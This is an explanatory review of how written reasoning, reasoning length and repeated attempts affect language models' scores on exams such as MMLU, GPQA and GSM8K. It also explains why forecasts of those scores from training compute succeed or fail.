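On MMLU, the gain from reasoning shrinks with model size within both the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, as it would if the curve had shifted slightly left. On MMLU-Pro, the gain grows with size, which is consistent with a higher ceiling. The Llama 3.1 evidence for this growth is weaker because the researchers' program could not find an answer in 8.5% of the smaller model's reasoned responses to MMLU-Pro, compared with 2.1% of the larger model's. Counting those responses as wrong would understate the smaller model's gain. The failure rates for the Qwen2 models were below 3%, so the growth in their gain is more reliable.

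Wang and colleagues found the same contrast for GPT-4o, which gained 19.1 points from reasoning on MMLU-Pro and 1.5 on MMLU.

The gains on MMLU come almost entirely from questions that involve calculation. Sprague and colleagues sorted questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response, and found that those with one accounted for as much as 95% of the improvement. Some business questions gained because they require arithmetic, while questions in history, law and psychology involve little calculation. Moral scenarios also gained in earlier studies, probably because each question requires two separate judgements.

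Sprague and colleagues studied why calculation matters by having models write a formal plan, such as a short program, and then solve it in different ways. Most of the benefit came from carrying out the steps in writing, and little came from writing a plan and then answering immediately. Running the plan through an ordinary program usually did better still. This helps explain why Gopher stayed at chance in high school mathematics at every size.

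Written reasoning also changes which subjects lag. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o scored higher on mathematics (76.1%) than on history (70.1%), while the untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, also reasoning in writing, scored lower on mathematics (30.4%) than on history (36.2%). Of these three subjects, law was the weakest for both models, at 51.0% for GPT-4o and 19.6% for Llama 3. Reasoning cannot supply missing facts, however. When Wang and colleagues examined 120 of GPT-4o's wrong answers, they attributed 39% to flawed reasoning, 35% to a lack of specialist knowledge and 12% to calculation errors.

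### Reasoning length as a second axis

The models in that comparison reasoned briefly because the prompt asked them to. Berti and colleagues describe a newer class, large reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning after pretraining and do much more computation while answering. This training rewards attempts that reach the right answer, and the models often write thousands of tokens before answering.

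A single pretraining run can therefore lead to many different scores, depending on later training and the length of the reasoning. Some developers let users set this length through an "effort" level, which leaves the model itself unchanged. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at several levels on the 198 hardest GPQA questions, with four attempts at each. The table below shows five of the models. The last column is the highest level tested, which differs between developers.

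| Model | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 64.0% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 72.6% | 86.1% | 87.9% | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.8% | 78.8% | 84.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| Inkling | 67.4% | 65.3% | 81.2% | 84.3% | 87.9% |

Luna's score varies by 26 points across reasoning levels, with no change in its training. At low effort, it matches Sol's score without reasoning. Luna trails Sol by 18 points without reasoning and by 3 at the highest level, so the weaker model gains more, as it would if reasoning moved the curve left. Scores above 90% leave too little room to tell whether reasoning also raised the ceiling. Most of these scores have a 95% confidence interval of ±3 to 6 points, so many differences between neighboring levels could be noise.

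A little reasoning can be worse than none, as the low-effort scores for Claude Sonnet 5 and Inkling suggest. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) shows the effect more clearly for a model taking MMMU, an exam whose questions include images:

| Maximum length of reasoning | Score |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 68.9% |
| 1,024 tokens | 61.6% |
| 2,000 | 67.7% |
| 4,000 | 72.3% |
| 8,000 | 75.2% |
| 16,000 | 76.0% |

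A tight limit on reasoning length probably cuts the model off before it reaches a conclusion. Once the limit is looser, successive doublings add 6.1, 4.6, 2.9 and 0.8 points. The score curve flattens when plotted against the logarithm of reasoning length, much as it does against training compute.

The length at which scores level off depends on the exam and the model. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) fits accuracy on basic mathematics with

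A(b) = A_max × (1 − exp(−b/τ)) + ε(b)

where b is the number of reasoning tokens, τ is about 1,000, and ε(b) covers errors that build up in long reasoning. Without ε, accuracy reaches 63% of its maximum at 1,000 tokens and 95% at 3,000. The formula can't hold for short reasoning, since its main term is zero when b is zero, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 92% with reasoning switched off. It does capture the plateau. OpenAI's o3 scored 97% at all three of its effort levels.

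*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) limited six models to between 1,000 and 256,000 tokens on contest mathematics. Models that normally reason briefly lost less accuracy under a tight limit, and this mattered more than their accuracy without a limit. Two models that score equally without a limit can therefore score very differently at 4,000 tokens.

Longer reasoning adds little on exams that depend on recall. GPT-5.2 gained 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro between medium and very high effort, according to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026). In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), the model Luna scored 53.4% on the medical exam MedXpertQA at low effort, using 331 tokens per question, and 53.0% at high effort, using 924. Luna had plenty of room to improve, but it may have lacked the medical knowledge.

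### How much training compute reasoning replaces

Sun and colleagues did not convert effort into training compute, which developers rarely publish for models such as Luna and Sol. A rough conversion is possible for the ordinary chain of thought in the table from Sprague and colleagues, if Meta trained both Llama 3.1 models on the same number of tokens. The larger model then took 8.75 times as much compute as the smaller one, and their direct-answer scores give the slope:

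| Exam | Direct-answer gain per tenfold compute | Gain from reasoning, 8-billion-parameter model | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15 points | 2.4 points | 1.4 times |
| MMLU-Pro | 18 points | 6.7 points | 2.3 times |
| GSM8K | 20 points | 66.3 points | about 1,900 times |

The GSM8K figure should not be taken literally, because it comes from extending a straight line to more than 1,000 times the smaller model's training compute. But the smaller model scored 86.4% on GSM8K with reasoning, while even the 70-billion-parameter model scored only 39.1% with direct answers, so reasoning is certainly equivalent to more than 8.75 times the training compute on this exam. The equivalent varies by exam. It should be larger on calculation for reasoning models that write far more, but how much larger can't be determined from these figures.

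### A scaling law for written answers

If a model writes out its answer, it can also try more than once. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it for a problem, they draw n attempts, count the s that succeed, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − (n − s choose k) / (n choose k)

For each problem, pass@k is 1 minus the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no success. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The exam's score is the average pass@k over its problems.

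Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted pass@k to training compute C with the law

−log(pass@k) = E0 + C0 × C^(−α)

Here k is the number of attempts, not the steepness of a sigmoid. E0, C0 and α are constants that depend on k. The team, which includes all three people who wrote the "mirage" paper, tested several checkpoints of each of eight Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Training compute ranged over five orders of magnitude, up to 2.16 × 10^22 FLOP. Each checkpoint attempted 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH.

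Solving for the pass rate gives

pass@k = exp(−E0) × exp(−C0 × C^(−α))

which is also an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Mathematicians call it a Gompertz curve. It starts from zero instead of chance, has a ceiling of exp(−E0), and is steepest at 37% of that ceiling, where a sigmoid is steepest halfway up.

On GSM8K, increasing k lowered E0 from about 2 to zero by around 100 attempts, and raised α from 0.12 at one attempt to 0.38 at 10,000. More attempts thus raised the ceiling and steepened the curve. To show the second effect alone, the table sets E0 to zero and chooses C0 so that both curves pass through 37% at 10^22 FLOP:

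| Training compute (FLOP) | α = 0.121 | α = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 17.5% | 0.4% |
| 10^21 | 26.7% | 9.3% |
| 10^22 | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 10^23 | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| 10^24 | 56.4% | 83.7% |

MATH is harder. Its E0 was still 0.45 at 10,000 attempts, which implies a ceiling of 64%, and its α reached 0.58.

The ceilings fitted to Pythia's trend are a poor guide to what other models can do. An E0 of 2 on GSM8K implies a maximum score of 14% with one attempt, however much compute is used. Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on different data and instruction-tuned, scored 86.4%.

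On exams with written answers, the law implies that a curve can have a flat stretch because too few attempts are counted. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average would almost always score zero on it with a single attempt, but it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts (its pass@1,000). Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put the point of emergence on GSM8K at 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP for models without extra practice. The Pythia checkpoints in this experiment were all trained with less compute than that, but their pass rates still rose with compute.

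Luck also raises pass rates when a model gets many attempts. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, and a program that guessed random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 would have a more than 99.9% chance of hitting a given answer in that range within 10,000 attempts. Some of the high pass rates at large k could therefore come from lucky guesses instead of correct reasoning. The problem is worse on multiple-choice exams, where someone guessing among four options has a 68% chance of getting a question right at least once in four attempts. To apply the law to MMLU with written reasoning, researchers would have to add a floor for guessing, as the sigmoid does.

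The law gave reliable forecasts only over a limited range. The researchers fitted it to checkpoints trained with less compute and predicted the result for the one trained with the most. For one or 100 attempts, the forecast was reliable if the fit included checkpoints within about two orders of magnitude of the target, with an error of about 10% in −log(pass@k). For 10,000 attempts, the fit needed checkpoints within about 1.5 orders of magnitude, and the error was larger.

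Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also tried replacing compute with the probability that a model gives to the worked solution supplied with each problem. The forecasts were about as accurate, but the fitted constants barely changed even when the fit used only models trained with five orders of magnitude less compute than the target. This relationship held steady where most small models' pass rates were very low, so the probability may be a better measure of early progress than the pass rate. They tested it only on Pythia's base models, which have had no reinforcement learning.

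## Where forecasts of exam scores go wrong

On both multiple-choice exams and mathematics problems, the probability a model gives to the right answer is easier to forecast than its score. In back-tests, sigmoids and ladder models forecast average scores well but missed the scores on some individual exams by ten points or more. Research since 2024 has tried to explain these errors and find methods that avoid them.

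### From probability to mark

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, a team that includes the three people who wrote the "mirage" paper, looked for the cause in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They followed the probability of the right option through the arithmetic that turns it into an accuracy score:

1. The scorer takes the log-probability of the right option, relative to everything else the model could have written.
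2. The exponential of that number is the option's probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of the listed options gives the right option's share.
4. The model earns the mark if no wrong option has a larger share.

The wrong options play no part until the division. An invented question shows how much they can matter:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Right option | Strongest wrong option | Other two options together | Log-probability of right option | Share of right option | Mark |
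|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2% | 1% | 1% | −3.91 | 50% | 1 |
| 10^22 | 4% | 6% | 2% | −3.22 | 33% | 0 |
| 10^23 | 8% | 7% | 2% | −2.53 | 47% | 1 |
| 10^24 | 16% | 20% | 4% | −1.83 | 40% | 0 |
| 10^25 | 32% | 6% | 2% | −1.14 | 80% | 1 |

The log-probability rises by 0.69 with every tenfold increase in compute, so its rank correlation with compute is 1. The rank correlation is 0.30 for the share and 0 for the mark.

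Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how models' results on real exam questions correlate with training compute. They used five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters and twelve multiple-choice exams, and treated each MMLU subject separately. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right option had a rank correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities left these correlations unchanged because it doesn't change the order of the models. When they divided the right option's probability by the total for all the options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Converting the resulting shares to a Brier score made little further difference, and converting them to accuracy weakened the correlations again. The measures ranked in the same order in at least 82% of their comparisons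 across exams and model families.

Scores therefore lose much of their predictability before each answer is marked right or wrong. This qualifies the 2023 argument about scoring rules, because the Brier score changes continuously but still depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues conclude that a continuous measure does not guarantee predictable scores.

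However, a mark that correlates weakly with compute can still be predictable. If every model in a family answers a question correctly, the mark doesn't vary with compute but is easy to forecast. Some of the drop in correlation from shares to accuracy could come from questions like this.

### Why errors on wrong options don't cancel

On a four-option question, a model always earns the mark if it puts more than 50% of its probability on the correct option, and never does if it puts less than 25% there. Between those values, the mark depends on how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. A model that scores just above chance probably has many questions in that range.

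Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that fluctuations in the probabilities of wrong options have effects on the score that don't average out over thousands of questions, because equal and opposite fluctuations can affect the mark differently. Suppose that on each of two questions, a model gives the right option 34% and the wrong ones 32%, 20% and 14%. On one question, 5 points move from the 20% option to the 32% option, which overtakes the right answer. On the other, 5 points move in the opposite direction and the model still answers correctly. The average probability of each wrong option is unchanged, but the model has lost a mark.

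This explains why the average probability of the wrong options is a poor guide to accuracy. But if such losses are about equally common at neighboring levels of compute, the exam score can still follow a smooth curve, as it did in many of the back-tests.

A forecaster could try to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question separately. This might work, because on several exams the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute increased. But for any given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The team did not try to make such forecasts.

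Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues recommend that developers who want a predictable signal track the probability of the right option before it is divided by the total for all the options. This could mislead developers when the options are lettered. A model that learns only to answer with a letter might raise the probability of each of the four letters from 1% to 20%. The log-probability of the right letter would then climb from −4.61 to −1.61, but its share of the total would stay at 25% and the model still couldn't answer the question. The measure is easier to forecast partly because it doesn't compare the right option with the others, as the exam does.

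### The same task in different experiments

Forecasters can also predict a score from a model's loss on some outside text. In the best case, the score has a straight-line relationship with a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. Lourie and colleagues checked how often this works, using results Gadre and colleagues published in 2024 for models trained on several web corpora. Only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) improved in this predictable way. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply.

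The 39% is the success rate for straight lines only. Lourie and colleagues count tasks that a sigmoid describes better among the 28 irregular ones, but Owen forecasts scores with sigmoids, as do Bhagia and colleagues. Lourie and colleagues object that sigmoids are hard to extrapolate, but some of these tasks might be predictable once scores have begun to rise.

The text used to measure the loss also matters. The researchers compared models trained on C4, a corpus of general web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a mixed corpus. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models scored higher at the same loss when the loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models scored higher when it was measured on code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when the loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models scored higher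 at the same loss on code.

The reversal probably occurs because RedPajama contains source code. Models trained on it predict code well for their general ability, so a C4-trained model with the same loss on code is likely to be better overall. A forecaster who compares training corpora by loss can therefore find either one better, depending on which text the loss is measured on. This reversal was on CoQA, not MMLU.

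Lourie and colleagues then compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of DataDecide, a project that trained small models on 25 corpora. To put the models on the same scale, they measured the loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints on C4 text. MMLU scores rose as loss fell in both experiments, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed greatly. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in DataDecide but changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' experiment. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in DataDecide because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

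Some of this irregularity comes from the testing rather than the models. The two experiments used different architectures, prompts and numbers of solved examples, and sometimes different answer formats. Gadre and colleagues' software gave CommonsenseQA fewer options than DataDecide's did, which raises the score a model can get by guessing. A version of the software also had wrong answers in its Social IQa answer key, so Lourie and colleagues left that test out of their analysis. A curve fitted to one laboratory's MMLU scores may fail to predict another's for reasons unrelated to compute.

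### Learning the curve from other training runs

If no single formula fits every task, a forecaster can try to learn the possible shapes of the score curve from past training runs. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a network called NeuNeu for this purpose in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*.

NeuNeu has 19.5 million parameters and forecasts a model's score on a task at a chosen later point, with a range of uncertainty. Its inputs are the model's scores on the task so far, the compute between those scores, and the probabilities that the model's latest checkpoint gives to 256,000 pieces of web text. The researchers kept these probabilities separate instead of averaging them because two models can have the same average loss and be good at different things. They trained NeuNeu on 144 DataDecide runs, which cover six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters on 24 corpora.

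Hu, Pan and colleagues tested NeuNeu by giving it the first 20% of a new training run and having it forecast the rest. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic fits, which use one sigmoid per task to convert loss into accuracy. The table shows the average error in points on five tests. It has columns for a version of NeuNeu that received only the scores, not the loss, and for always predicting the task's average score from the training data.

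| Test | Always the average | Logistic fit | NeuNeu without losses | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.87 | 3.57 | 2.11 | 2.02 |
| HellaSwag | 6.59 | 4.01 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| ARC Challenge | 5.29 | 3.20 | 1.57 | 1.41 |
| WinoGrande | 3.45 | 1.66 | 1.77 | 1.46 |
| BoolQ | 7.03 | 6.47 | 5.69 | 5.28 |

The logistic fit for MMLU barely beat the constant forecast, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the model's true loss at every later checkpoint. A real forecaster would have to predict that loss as well.

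The comparison also favors NeuNeu because it had the early scores of the run it was forecasting, and the logistic fit had none. The researchers estimated that about 90% of the improvement over the logistic fits came from learning from those scores, and only 10% from the separate probabilities. The logistic fits also had to cover 24 training corpora with one curve per task, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that the relation between loss and test performance depends mainly on the corpus. A sigmoid fitted to a single recipe can do much better, as it did in the MMLU forecasts from the ladder models.

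The headline figures mostly reflect MMLU. The 66 tasks appear to be its 57 subjects and nine other tests, because averaging the published errors with those weights gives 3.57 for the logistic fits and 1.99 for NeuNeu. The MMLU error of 2.02 is therefore an average of the errors on single subjects, and the error on the whole exam could be smaller. Part of the 2.02 may be unavoidable, since one changed answer moves the score on a 100-question subject by a point.

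The large share of MMLU subjects also weakens the claim that NeuNeu works on tasks it wasn't trained on. Hu and colleagues held out 13 tasks at random and found slightly lower errors on them than on the rest. But on average, about 11 of those 13 would be MMLU subjects, and the network had trained on dozens of similar ones.

Models unlike those in the training data were harder to forecast. For the Pythia family and OLMo-Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that combines attention with a recurrent design, the logistic fits had errors about four times as large as for familiar models trained from new random starts. Hu and colleagues describe this as a failure on new architectures. But Pythia models are transformers like those in the training data and also differ in corpus and size, so architecture may not be the main cause. NeuNeu also beat the logistic fits on these models.

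The uncertainty ranges were fairly reliable. The range meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%. When predicting which of two runs would finish with the higher score on a task, NeuNeu was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic fits and 50% for random guessing.

A developer could use this to stop weak runs early, but not to decide whether to start a run. Compute also grows only fivefold between 20% of a run and its end, whereas Bhagia and colleagues forecast scores at nearly a hundred times the compute of their largest ladder model.

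### Forecasting question by question

Truong and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave the forecast more structure. Their item response model links ability to compute with a straight line, and one version also includes each question's discrimination. In that version, the expected result on a question is

p = σ(d × (θ − z))

where θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty, d is its discrimination and σ is the sigmoid function. Suppose that a model's ability is 0 at 10^22 FLOP and rises by 1 with every tenfold increase. An easy question with z = −1 and d = 1 goes from 73% at 10^22 to 95% at 10^24. A hard one with z = 2 and d = 2 goes from 2% to 50%. The average of the two goes from 37% to 73%.

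Treating difficulty as a property of the question and ability as a property of the model lets researchers estimate difficulties from existing models, measure a new model's ability with a few well-chosen questions, and predict its results on the rest. Psychologists estimate difficulty from right and wrong answers. Truong and colleagues instead used the probability that a model assigns to the text of the right option, which provides more information. In a simulation with 100 questions that differed only in difficulty, their method recovered the difficulties almost exactly from two test-takers, whereas using right-or-wrong answers required at least 64.

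They applied the method to DataDecide's checkpoints and 37,682 exam questions. They estimated the questions' difficulties using models trained on five of the 25 corpora. For models trained on the other 20, they asked 50 questions per exam, fitted the line to the smaller models, and forecast which corpus would produce the best 1-billion-parameter model.

Their main measure is decision accuracy, the share of pairs of corpora that the forecast puts in the right order. It can't be compared directly with Owen's error of 6 points or NeuNeu's error of 2. On MMLU and the two ARC exams, the method did about as well as a conventional two-step fit to the same probabilities. It did better on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and Social IQa, and found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

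Truong and colleagues attribute the failures to exams whose questions are too alike. The standard deviation of question difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.55 on ARC Challenge. Choosing questions cleverly gains little if they are all about equally hard and separate models about equally well. But this explanation is as much about the method as the exam. NeuNeu's error was smallest on HellaSwag, so HellaSwag scores are not inherently unpredictable.

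Ability measured on easy questions also predicted how scores on harder ones would rise. On ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, the two estimates of ability had a correlation of 0.99. But this method can't forecast scores on a new exam, because it needs the difficulties of the hard questions first. The researchers estimated these from models that had already answered the questions, including models of the target size. Truong and colleagues also warn that difficulties estimated with one testing procedure may not carry over to another.

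### Larger models

All these experiments used small open models. In the study by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, the model trained with the most compute was a 7-billion-parameter OLMo, at about 10^23 FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, a 2024 model, took roughly 60 times as much. Truong and colleagues forecast scores for models with 1 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues tested NeuNeu on models with up to 12 billion. None of this work shows how accurately anyone can forecast a frontier model's exam scores.

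Exam scores may be easier or harder to forecast for larger models. As models become more confident, there should be fewer questions where the probabilities of the wrong options affect whether the model is marked correct. But frontier models reason in writing and are trained with reinforcement learning, so they don't answer by comparing the probabilities of four options. Hu and colleagues note that tasks with written answers may scale differently from the classification tasks they studied.

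Developers may be able to forecast better than the published research suggests. OpenAI said its methods for GPT-4 had "very predictable behavior across multiple scales". Outsiders can't reproduce its forecasts without knowing GPT-4's training compute.
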